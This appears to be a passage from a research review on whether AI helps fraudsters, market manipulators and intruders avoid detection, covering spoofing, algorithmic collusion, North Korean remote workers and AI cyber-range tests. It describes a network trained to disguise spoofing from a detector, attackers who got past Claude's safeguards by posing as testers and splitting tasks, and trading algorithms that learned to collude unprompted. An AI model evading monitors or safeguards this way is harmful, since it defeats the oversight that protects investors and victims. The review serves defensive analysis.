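Closer review may come too late to stop the first payments, since it starts only after suspicious activity on the account. The review still helps the bank close the account and trace connected ones. Offenders could also learn to make an account look normal. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* warns that advanced schemes can simulate ordinary transactions, though it gives no example of a criminal doing so.

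The banks reporting to FinCEN suspected AI but had not necessarily confirmed it, and their reports would not include accounts that never aroused suspicion. The alert therefore shows that false identities got through, but not how often, or how many would have failed without AI. Criminals have long opened accounts with stolen identities and conventional forgeries. FinCEN's statement that AI lowers the cost, time and resources needed is mainly about attackers' effort.

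FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) still refers banks to the alert in connection with romance and investment scams, where the money often passes through accounts like these.

Sumsub, which sells identity checks, reported a fourfold increase in deepfakes detected in fraud between 2023 and 2024, a figure that Chandra and colleagues repeat. A vendor's count can rise because it gains customers or improves its detector, even if the share of forged applications stays the same. FinCEN confirms that banks' reports increased but not by how much, so the fourfold figure remains unproven. Jagtiani and colleagues support their warning about AI with a survey in which 79% of institutions experienced payments fraud, but that figure covers attempted and actual fraud of every kind.

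### North Korean workers with American identities

Employers who hire remotely face a similar problem, except that a successful applicant receives a computer and access to the company's systems. North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies this way to earn money for the state.

In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a court had sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million. It used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, so an applicant's details could match official records. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home, which made the workers appear to be in the United States. Federal agents seized more than 90 laptops there in October 2023.

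The scheme began in 2020, about two years before the release of ChatGPT, so using a false identity to get hired doesn't require generative AI. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have recognised a stolen but genuine identity. The laptops were a weak point because they had to be kept somewhere, and the use of stolen identities created false income records in the real owners' names.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, unknowingly hired a North Korean worker. According to its July 2024 account, he passed four video interviews and a background check using a real American's stolen identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. When his company laptop arrived, it began loading malware, and KnowBe4's security software raised the alert that exposed him.

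AI companies' investigations show that such workers now use AI for much more than photographs. In its February 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI described accounts that resembled the North Korean schemes. Their users generated CVs, cover letters, and excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or logging in from unauthorised countries. An employer could notice such behaviour without examining any images, but a plausible excuse makes it easier to dismiss.

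In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic found that North Korean workers had depended on Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the job, although they apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. This reduces attacker effort, because the state no longer has to train each worker for years. It also makes the fraud harder for employers to prevent or detect. Interviews and coding tests used to exclude people without the necessary skills, and poor work could expose anyone who got through. An employer who is satisfied with the work has less reason to check the laptop's location.

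## Market manipulation: trades and news that look legitimate

A market supervisor can usually find out who placed an order, because firms report their transactions, but still has to work out why. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines market manipulation as intentional conduct that deceives investors by controlling or artificially affecting the market for a security. The same order can therefore be legal or illegal depending on the trader's purpose.

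The two classic methods of market manipulation are spreading false information, such as news of an invented takeover bid, and placing orders that trick other traders into thinking many people want to buy or sell. AI could help with both. The evidence on false information includes real cases, but the research on AI-driven trading described below comes from simulated markets.

### Placing orders one means to cancel

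An exchange keeps a list of unfilled orders, called the order book. Traders watch it because a long queue of buyers suggests that the price will rise. In this invented example, a share trades at about 10.00:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10.02 | | 300 |
| 10.01 | | 200 |
| 9.99 | 200 | |
| 9.98 | 300 | |

A manipulator who owns 200 shares could sell them at once for 9.99 each. Instead, she enters an order to buy 5,000 shares at 9.98, which she hopes nobody will fill. Buyers now seem to want 5,500 shares, while sellers offer only 500. Other traders, many of them computer programs, respond to this apparent demand by raising their bids to 10.03. She sells her 200 shares at that price and cancels the large order, and the bids fall back to 9.99. She has made 8 more than she would have honestly, at the expense of whoever bought her shares.

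This practice is called spoofing. It carries some risk, because someone might sell her the 5,000 shares before she cancels. The profit from one round is small, but a program can repeat the trick all day. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) reproduces an example from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which an alleged spoofer pushed a price down to buy and then up to sell within 0.6 seconds.

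### From an alert to proof of intent

Surveillance software searches trading records for patterns like this one. A single cancelled order proves little, because honest traders cancel orders constantly. Market makers, for example, offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices, so they have to cancel and replace their orders whenever the market moves. It is more suspicious when a trader repeatedly enters a large order on one side of the book, trades on the other side and then cancels the large order.

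After an alert, investigators look for evidence of the trader's intent, often in messages. Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in an American court in 2016, had asked a software supplier for a function that would cancel his orders when the market came close to them. Such a request is hard to explain as legitimate trading.

AI could weaken surveillance at either stage, by making manipulative orders look so ordinary that the software raises no alert, or by leaving investigators no message to find. A trader who tells a learning algorithm to maximise profit never has to mention spoofing. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines this second possibility in a model market with built-in weaknesses, and finds that algorithms can learn to exploit them by trial and error. It recommends care in choosing what such algorithms are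 rewarded for.

### A manipulator that learns to look honest

Wang and Wellman studied the first possibility by setting a manipulator against a detector in a simulated market. The manipulator bought shares, pushed the price up with large false buy orders just below the best bid, and then sold. In half the runs it did the reverse. A second trader made the same purchases and sales without false orders, and a third was an honest market maker. By rerunning the same market with each trader, the researchers could measure how far the false orders had moved the price. In one run, the manipulator and the second trader each bought a share at 99,908. The second trader sold it at 100,044 and the manipulator at 100,102.

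A detector first learned to tell the manipulator's orders from the market maker's. Then a second neural network, the generator, learned to rewrite the manipulator's orders so that the detector would mistake them for market making. Its training minimised the sum of two penalties:

> total penalty = penalty for being recognised + penalty for changing the original orders

The second penalty was meant to preserve the effect on the price. After each round, a new detector trained on all the disguises so far and the generator adapted again. Wang and Wellman tested the results on 2,048 simulated markets:

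| Trader | Average profit | Effect on price (original spoofing = 1) | Caught by existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 1 | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 0.50 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| Same trades, no false orders | 324 | 0 | – | – |
| Honest market maker | 121 | 0.15 | – | – |

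With the first disguise, the existing detector caught fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and the false orders still added 38 to the manipulator's profit, down from 87 without it. By the second round, the false orders added nothing. The manipulator earned 310, slightly less than the trader who placed no false orders, though the difference could be due to chance. With the third disguise, the manipulator moved the price hardly more than an honest market maker did.

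Escaping detection made the manipulation less effective because the features that deceive other traders also give the manipulator away. A large, one-sided order close to the current price suggests strong demand but is also easy to spot. The later disguises used smaller orders spread over both sides of the book, which look legitimate but give other traders little indication of demand. They were also riskier. In the third round, the manipulator made 59 unwanted trades for every 100 times it entered the market to place orders, whereas the original version made none.

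A real supervisor could not count on catching 100% after retraining. The detector had thousands of correctly labelled examples of each disguise and only had to distinguish them from one kind of honest trader. According to Wang and Wellman, few real order records have been identified as manipulation. Without such examples, a supervisor might take months or years to retrain its software, and the manipulator could profit from the first disguise until then.

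The simulation also gave the manipulator an advantage, since the generator could practise against the detector as often as necessary, which an outsider can't normally do with a supervisor's software. But the generator was a small network designed to stay close to the original orders. Wang and Wellman leave open the possibility that a more capable system that maximised profit directly might find a disguise that costs less.

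Exchanges can also make spoofing less useful without detecting it. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) simulates a market that hides part of the order book, so that false orders there cannot mislead anyone. When simulated spoofers probed for the hidden information, the effort and risk of probing exceeded the gains. This protection does not depend on how honest an order looks, but honest traders also lose some information.

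### Why two traders might hold back

Spoofers intend to deceive, but learning algorithms may harm other investors without anyone intending it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated algorithms that learned to limit their trading in a way that raised their joint profits, without communicating or being programmed to cooperate.

An invented example shows why this pays. Two traders know that an asset is worth 112, while everyone else expects 100. Each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises to 108 and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each buys only 3, the price rises to 106 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. But each would be tempted to buy more while the other holds back:

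| First trader's profit | Second trader buys 3 | Second trader buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First trader buys 3 | 18 | 15 |
| First trader buys 4 | 20 | 16 |

Whatever the second trader does, the first earns more by buying 4. Competition therefore leads both to buy 4 and earn 16. In general, if *n* informed traders see a gap *g* between an asset's true and expected value, and each unit traded moves the price by *λ*, the two benchmarks are:

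> competitive order = g ÷ ((n + 1) × λ)
>
> cartel order = g ÷ (2 × n × λ)

Human traders could agree to buy 3 each, but they would normally have to talk to each other, and a supervisor might find their messages. In a large enough market, each would also need a way to notice when the other broke the agreement.

The algorithms in the simulation used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each algorithm kept a table of how profitable it expected each order size to be in each situation. The situation consisted of the last price, the asset's last true value and its current true value. After each trade, the algorithm updated one entry:

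> new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate *α* was 0.01, so one trade changed the estimate only slightly. The factor *ρ* was 0.95, which gave future profits almost as much weight as current ones. At first, the algorithms mostly chose orders at random, but as they gained experience, they increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate.

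### Punishment and bad luck

In markets with little random trading, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy. Both placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately. If the price had moved too far, usually because a trader had been more aggressive, both placed large orders for about two periods and then returned to small ones. An algorithm that traded more aggressively therefore made a quick profit followed by a loss.

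The algorithms arrived at this behaviour by trial and error, without reasoning about each other. Large orders looked best in the early, random phase, but once both algorithms used them all the time, profits fell, and so did the estimates of what large orders would earn. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders did better after a moderate price movement, while large orders remained the best choice after a big one. When both algorithms followed these estimates, the large orders that came after a big price movement worked like a threat.

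The two algorithms' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or about 10% above the competitive level. The invented example gives a similar figure, since three quarters of the way from 16 to 18 is 17.5, or 9% more than 16.

Dou and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they disturbed the price from outside. The algorithms did not react to a tiny disturbance but traded aggressively after larger ones. Second, they removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs. The extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the algorithms had been using the price to monitor each other.

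In markets with a lot of random trading, an algorithm can infer too little about the other from the price for this to work. The algorithms still earned more than the competitive profit, but this came from a mistake in learning. A large order sometimes loses heavily by chance. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a large order does well by chance, the algorithm keeps placing large orders and its estimate soon becomes realistic. Because only the unlucky errors last, both algorithms end up too cautious. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade aggressively for a period, the other did not react.

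Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less accurate and trading more costly for others. With little random trading, each algorithm earned about 54 units on average, and investors who ignored news about the asset's value lost about 108. They would have lost most of that to competitive traders too. Collusion accounted for roughly 5 of the 54 units each algorithm earned.

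### No agreement to find

American antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. According to Dou and colleagues, collusion between algorithms therefore falls largely outside current law, even though investors suffer much the same harm as from human collusion. A supervisor could read every message at both firms and find no evidence, because no one at either firm had agreed to collude.

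Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" and asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" His objection is more convincing for the second mechanism, because traders who place small orders after overestimating the danger of large ones are not cooperating in any ordinary sense. Dou and colleagues accept that an earlier definition of algorithmic collusion might exclude this case. The first mechanism is harder to dismiss as normal caution, because the algorithms punish aggressive trading at a cost to themselves. But Brown's point also shows how difficult a prosecution would be, since a defendant could make the same argument in court.

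It is uncertain whether any of this happens in real markets. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two of the researchers, introduces the study as demonstrating an "ever-present risk". That is too strong a claim for a simulation whose main version has two traders. Adding traders reduced the collusion, and a real market may have dozens of informed firms. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They also report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, had said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but his remark alone does not establish this.

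Learning was also slow, taking between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods. At one trade per second during American trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Firms can avoid the wait by training their algorithms in simulated markets, as hedge funds often do. But a fund's simulation does not contain its rivals' algorithms, so its own algorithms would have to learn to cooperate with copies of themselves and then encounter similar algorithms in the real market.

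Collusion is more likely if many firms buy similar systems. In the earlier version, all the algorithms were identical, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They argue that funds would be reluctant to switch to better algorithms because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. That prospect probably wouldn't deter them, since the first fund to upgrade would profit until the others caught up.

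### Access to the algorithms

Unlike the researchers, a supervisor trying to detect such collusion does not know the asset's true value and cannot calculate what competitive traders would have earned. Nobody in a real market knows the true value at the time, so a profit 10% above the competitive level could easily pass for skill.

*AI e abusi di mercato* (Consulich, Maugeri and colleagues, 2023), a legal study published by the Italian market supervisor Consob but not representing its views, discusses how the law could respond. A law that considered only the effect on prices could punish firms whose algorithms moved the market for legitimate reasons. Requiring intent could let nearly everyone off, because a self-learning system may do things that its designer neither wanted nor foresaw. A fixed list of forbidden trading patterns would not solve the problem either, since an algorithm can learn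 new patterns faster than legislators can ban them.

One option is to make firms give the supervisor access to their algorithms and explain how they work. Another is to require designers to build in rules that block abusive trades, and to impose administrative penalties on those who don't. Investigators would then not have to prove that anyone intended a particular trade. Italy now punishes AI-assisted manipulation more heavily, but this does not make it easier to detect.

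Access would let a supervisor repeat the tests that Dou and colleagues ran. It could put two firms' algorithms in a simulated market, force one to trade aggressively and see whether the other retaliated. It could also withhold past prices and check whether profits fell. These tests would reveal price-trigger collusion, but they would probably miss the second mechanism, in which the algorithms do not react to each other. The supervisor would also need the algorithms of all the firms involved, some of which may be in countries where it has no authority.

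A shared supplier would be easier to find. If several firms had bought the same trading system, they would have contracts and invoices for it, even if they had never spoken to each other.

### False news before and after generative AI

On 22 May 2023, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-generated. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% but recovered within minutes, after local officials said there had been no explosion. It is unknown whether the person who made the image profited from the fall.

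Ten years earlier, in April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and falsely reported an attack on the White House. This did more damage: American share prices fell by about 1% before recovering, also within minutes. The two events differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but they suggest that a trusted sender can matter more than a realistic picture. AI can produce a realistic picture, but it does not by itself give an offender control of a news agency's account.

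Forged takeover bids are also older than generative AI. In 2015, an investor submitted a false offer for the cosmetics company Avon, and its shares briefly rose sharply. In a recent British case, Christopher Woolcott tried a similar scheme with help from ChatGPT and failed. He bought almost £70,000 worth of shares in Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company, between May and November 2024. He then invented a private equity firm that wanted to buy the whole company for £154 million, about twice its market value. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) gives details from the court hearing.

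Woolcott forged a letter from HSBC showing £217 million in an account, and another from an invented solicitor at a real law firm. He told investigators he had used ChatGPT for templates and guidance, downloaded logos from Google and improvised the signatures. He also met Touchstone's chief executive at a London hotel, using a false name and a fake Boston accent, and pressed for a public announcement.

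The company's executives quickly noticed inconsistencies. The chief executive thought the offer "too good to be true" because it was in cash and almost double the share price. More polished documents would not have made that price more plausible. Woolcott might have done better with ordinary investors, who had less chance to check the bid. He had joined an online discussion group for Touchstone shareholders and planned to leak the news there.

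ChatGPT did not make Woolcott harder to trace either. Tech Times UK reports that investigators used transaction reports, phone records, receipts and security camera footage, and linked the three phone numbers of his invented characters to a single handset. He pleaded guilty to fraud and forgery, and the FCA announced in *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026) that a court had given him a two-year suspended sentence in November 2026. In this proven case, AI saved an offender some effort, but the charges did not concern deceptive orders or trading algorithms, so the conviction is not evidence of whether AI can hide those from a supervisor.

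In a Chinese case from 2026, AI-written text did reach the public. *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report on 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, describes a man in Sichuan who used a language model to write an article of about 3,000 characters on the stock market. The article contained invented news about a stamp duty and about rules that would let investors buy and sell the same shares in one day. Police found that he wanted to earn money from web traffic and imposed an administrative penalty. The report mentions no effect on share prices and no trading by the man. Someone who profits from clicks leaves no suspicious trades for a market supervisor to find, although police can still trace the article.

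### Detecting and correcting false stories

Software can look for false promotion in the text, in how prices react, or in both. *Hide-and-Shill* (2025) describes a detector for cryptocurrency markets that links online posts to later movements in a token's price. The test included 20,000 artificial cases of manipulation written by a language model, which kept changing its wording to avoid detection. The detector still had an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of manipulation it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct.

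If half the test cases were manipulation, a score of 0.90 could mean that the detector catches 90% of manipulation and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate cases. If only 1% of cases were manipulation, about 8% of that detector's alerts would be correct. The artificial cases may also be easier or harder to recognise than manipulation by people with money at stake.

Some market protections work even if nobody recognises a fake. European exchanges can suspend trading when a price moves sharply in a short time, whether the cause is a real event, a generated image or a faulty algorithm. A pause gives officials and journalists time to check the story. Consob can also order those responsible to publish a correction.

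Correcting a false story may not undo all the damage. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that investors may continue to act on a story even when they know it is false, and that deepfakes make this worse. Anyone who sold in the minutes before a correction has already taken the loss. To recover it, they would have to find the person who spread the story, who may never have traded.

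## Computer intrusion: success on test networks and detection on real ones

It is hard to measure whether AI helps intruders stay hidden, because an intruder who copies a company's files leaves the originals in place, and the company may never learn of the theft. Payment fraud, by contrast, sooner or later shows up as money missing from the company's accounts. The most striking results of 2026 concern whether a model can break into a test network at all. Evidence on detection comes mainly from security firms that investigate real break-ins.

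### The defender's clock

The time a security team has to act depends on three intervals. The first runs from when a software flaw becomes known until someone exploits it, and the company can install a fix during this time. The second, breakout time, runs from an intruder's entry into one machine until the intruder spreads to others. The third, dwell time, runs from the intruder's entry until discovery.

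The firms that publish these figures can only describe the intrusions they see. Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigates break-ins for organisations that call it in, usually after something has gone badly wrong. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of this work from 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) sells security software, and its annual threat report for 2025 draws on what its analysts saw while following more than 280 named groups. CrowdStrike's later *Threat Hunting Report* covers the 12 months to June 2026. It also counts automated attacks for the first time, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), which makes comparisons with earlier editions unreliable. SecurityBrief UK gives that report's main figure on how soon attackers exploit a flaw after someone publishes code that demonstrates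 it (a proof of concept).

| Interval | Latest figure | Intrusions it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a repair to exploitation | Mean of −7 days | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 |
| Proof of concept to exploitation | 88% within 48 hours | CrowdStrike's observations, first half of 2026 |
| Entry to spread | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Criminal intrusions in CrowdStrike's data, 2025 |
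| Entry to discovery | Median 14 days | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 |
| Entry to discovery, spies and North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 |

The negative number means that exploitation began, on average, a week before a repair existed. Kutscher concludes from this that attackers routinely strike before the repair comes out. That may be true, but a mean doesn't establish it. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the repair and a tenth flaw 115 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days. The 88% is a share of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed. It excludes flaws that nobody exploited, so it does not mean that attackers exploit 88% of all flaws within two days.

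CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes in 2025 is a 65% increase in speed, which puts the 2024 average at about 48 minutes. A security team that needs 10 minutes to notice an alert and 30 minutes to isolate the machine would have finished 8 minutes before the average breakout in 2024, but 11 minutes after it in 2025. Speed can therefore hurt the defender even if it does nothing to hide the intruder, because the team's software may flag as many intrusions as before, but no longer in time.

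CrowdStrike credits AI with the acceleration. Mandiant recorded a far larger one among criminals who specialise in breaking in and then hand the victim over to another group, such as one that encrypts files for ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. A better division of labour can save as much time as a language model, so a fast intrusion is not in itself evidence of AI.

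### Why a median of 14 days is hard to interpret

Between 2024 and 2025, median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days to 14, and the share of victims who first found evidence of the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Median dwell time was nine days for those victims and 25 days for victims who learned of the intrusion from someone else, according to longform.social.

Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to intruders who settled in routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, which often cannot run ordinary monitoring software. One piece of malware used on such devices stayed in place for almost 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the malware they can no longer work out how the intruder got in. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. *Nowhere, man* (2026),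 from Sophos, another company that responds to break-ins, likewise reports no major change for practical defence.

Dwell time would be a poor measure of AI's effect anyway, because it covers only intrusions that someone discovered. If AI helped some intruders avoid discovery altogether, the median would not rise. It could even fall as AI made attacks more effective. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands money, so if it finishes in one day instead of seven, the dwell time is six days shorter even though defenders are no better at detecting the intrusion.

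There are signs that criminals use AI specifically to thwart defenders. CrowdStrike says one group erased forensic evidence with AI-written scripts, and Kutscher mentions malware that queries a language model as it runs to evade detection. Erasing evidence hampers tracing as well as detection. But intruders deleted logs long before they had language models, and neither report compares how often they avoided being caught before and after they started using them.

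Microsoft (2026) sees a larger change, writing in its annual report for July 2025 to June 2026 that AI has shortened the security cycle from days to minutes. The company has also warned that AI has given attackers the advantage over defenders, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mandiant, because Microsoft's period runs six months later and models improved a great deal in that time. All of these firms sell protection against the threats they describe, though Mandiant and Sophos still play down AI's role.

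### Twelve runs, twelve break-ins

The clearest evidence of that improvement comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which researchers test attacks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later completed both of AISI's ranges. It solved the second, which imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

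AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest one in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with an unrelated infrastructure fault ending the other run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

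*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a test network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. AISI built it with a security firm, without planting a way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no company account. They received the goal of recovering the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator, and no further help. They did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges: they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

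GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These prices suggest that the models would save attackers a lot of effort, but AISI didn't measure that saving. It ran no human team on the network for comparison and did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. AISI had meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a router error let them reach protected internal systems directly. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.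 Zorz reports that the network ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team, and no person or AI responded to incidents.

According to AISI, the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering them. The test network was small, had no real users and stood entirely on the company's own premises. Most organisations use cloud services, and it isn't obvious whether a model would find a cloud network easier or harder.

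### Why the score says little about detection

A run on Zero Energy counted as a success when the model obtained the administrator's password. Setting off an alarm at every step would not have changed the score, because nobody was there to respond. AISI noted that models in the April test were likewise not penalised for actions that would trigger alerts. It concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

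An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model performs all of them perfectly, and each step has the same independent chance of causing an alert that leads someone to intervene:

> chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − chance of intervention per step)^32

If the chance of intervention is 5% per step, the model finishes unnoticed in 19% of attempts. At 10%, it does so in only 3%. The same model scores 100% on a test network without a security team. The real figures could be much higher than 19% and 3%, because the steps are not independent and a team that misses the first signs may well miss the rest. But two models with identical test scores could differ widely in how often they are caught.

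The running times lead to a similar conclusion. A 15-hour attack leaves plenty of time for the team in the earlier example, which isolates a machine within 40 minutes of an alert, as long as an early step causes one. A company that takes 14 days to discover an intruder would find out long after the attack had finished. Zero Energy does establish that a carefully configured network with automated protection may no longer be enough to stop a capable model. Companies that had relied on strong configuration to make up for weak monitoring have lost some of that protection.

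### Tests in which someone fights back

A few researchers have tested AI attackers against defenders, though so far the defenders have mostly been other AI models. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% on networks without defenders and 0% to 55% on networks with AI defenders. On one set of eight small and medium-sized networks, the best defenders stopped the attackers from reaching any of their goals, at a cost as low as $1.31 per session.

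The defenders did less well on a simulated company network. A defender running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attackers took and cut the number of machines they compromised by 45%, but the attackers still got in. On a military network, the same defender lost none of 15 machines in 48 minutes. The study came out in April 2026, so it doesn't measure how these defenders would do against the Astra models.

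These experiments record whether defenders stopped an attack, and are good evidence that a success rate from an undefended network does not apply to a defended one. The success rates do not show how often a defender would have cut off honest users. An AI could stop every attack by disconnecting every machine, but it would also cut off every honest user. Such disconnections would probably do more harm in a company with thousands of employees than on a test network.

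The study also found that monitoring was the critical factor, and that attackers used login credentials every time they succeeded in moving from one machine to another. In the records, a login with a stolen password looks like a login by the password's owner. To detect the intruder, whether a person or a program, a security team has to notice that the time, place or sequence of logins is unusual.

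AI intruders leave traces. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents that simulate attacks for defensive purposes, found behaviour that standard monitoring products already look for, such as repeated use of certain system tools and attempts to read stored passwords. It leaves to future work which of these traces would have raised a confident alert and which would have gone unnoticed. The tests described here do not establish whether an AI agent is easier to detect than a skilled human intruder because it tries more things, or harder to detect because it needs less time.

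### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an operation that the company had noticed two months earlier. A group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded, and Anthropic did not name the victims. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

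Anthropic discovered the operation by monitoring its own users. The operators had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences, and they had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless alone. This worked for a while, but according to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually exposed them. The model was making thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by hand. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed the accounts, and alerted the affected organisations and the authorities.

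Security researchers criticised the report for offering little that anyone could check. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could have looked for on their own networks. Outsiders could not verify the link to China or the estimate of 80% to 90%. Anthropic also had to correct its initial figure of "thousands of requests per second". Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that other users could not.

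Later events have answered part of this criticism. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that CrowdStrike traced four other attackers who used AI agents between May and August 2026. CrowdStrike names Claude Code in all four cases. One attacker compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and took medical records from at least one. These cases leave little doubt that agents can carry out real intrusions, though they don't confirm the details of the 2025 campaign.

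The security researcher Kevin Beaumont raised another objection, which matters more for detection. The 2025 attackers used freely available hacking tools, and Beaumont argued that existing security software would most likely still recognise those tools. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether any victims noticed the intruders before it warned them. The case is therefore good evidence that AI saved the attackers work, but hardly any evidence that it made the break-ins harder to detect than if people had used the same tools without it.

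The Argentine case suggests how an agent might still leave a security team with too little time. When security controls blocked the agent's first attempt inside one network, it switched to a different approach after 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. The alert would have given a clear warning, but if someone had taken ten minutes to open it, the agent would have abandoned the blocked attempt more than nine minutes earlier.

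### What the model's supplier can see

Each of the 30 organisations in the 2025 campaign could see only its own network, where an intruder with valid login details looks like an employee. Anthropic could see the instructions for the attacks on all of them. It also saw the attackers' cover story, how they split the work into small tasks and how fast the requests came, none of which would be recognisable in any victim's logs.

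A supplier has to look at the whole pattern to use this view, because filters that judge single requests would miss it, as they did with the romance scams. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes monitoring that takes in more context for users the company considers high-risk, and stricter limits on what the model will do for them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

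An 8.5% failure rate is still high when a user can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a user who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The user would also leave a record of refusals, which the supplier can act on even if the model eventually complies.

If an attacker downloads a model and runs it on his own machines, no supplier receives his requests, so none can notice the pattern, close his account or warn the victims. The victims' own monitoring is unaffected, because the traces on their networks don't depend on where the model runs. If he instead buys illegal access to a commercial model through a reseller, the supplier still processes his requests but may know only the reseller's account.

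Attackers already use both routes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency blames the wide availability of hacking frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But it says that none of the exploited weaknesses are new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. This suggests that AI is reducing the effort attackers need. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

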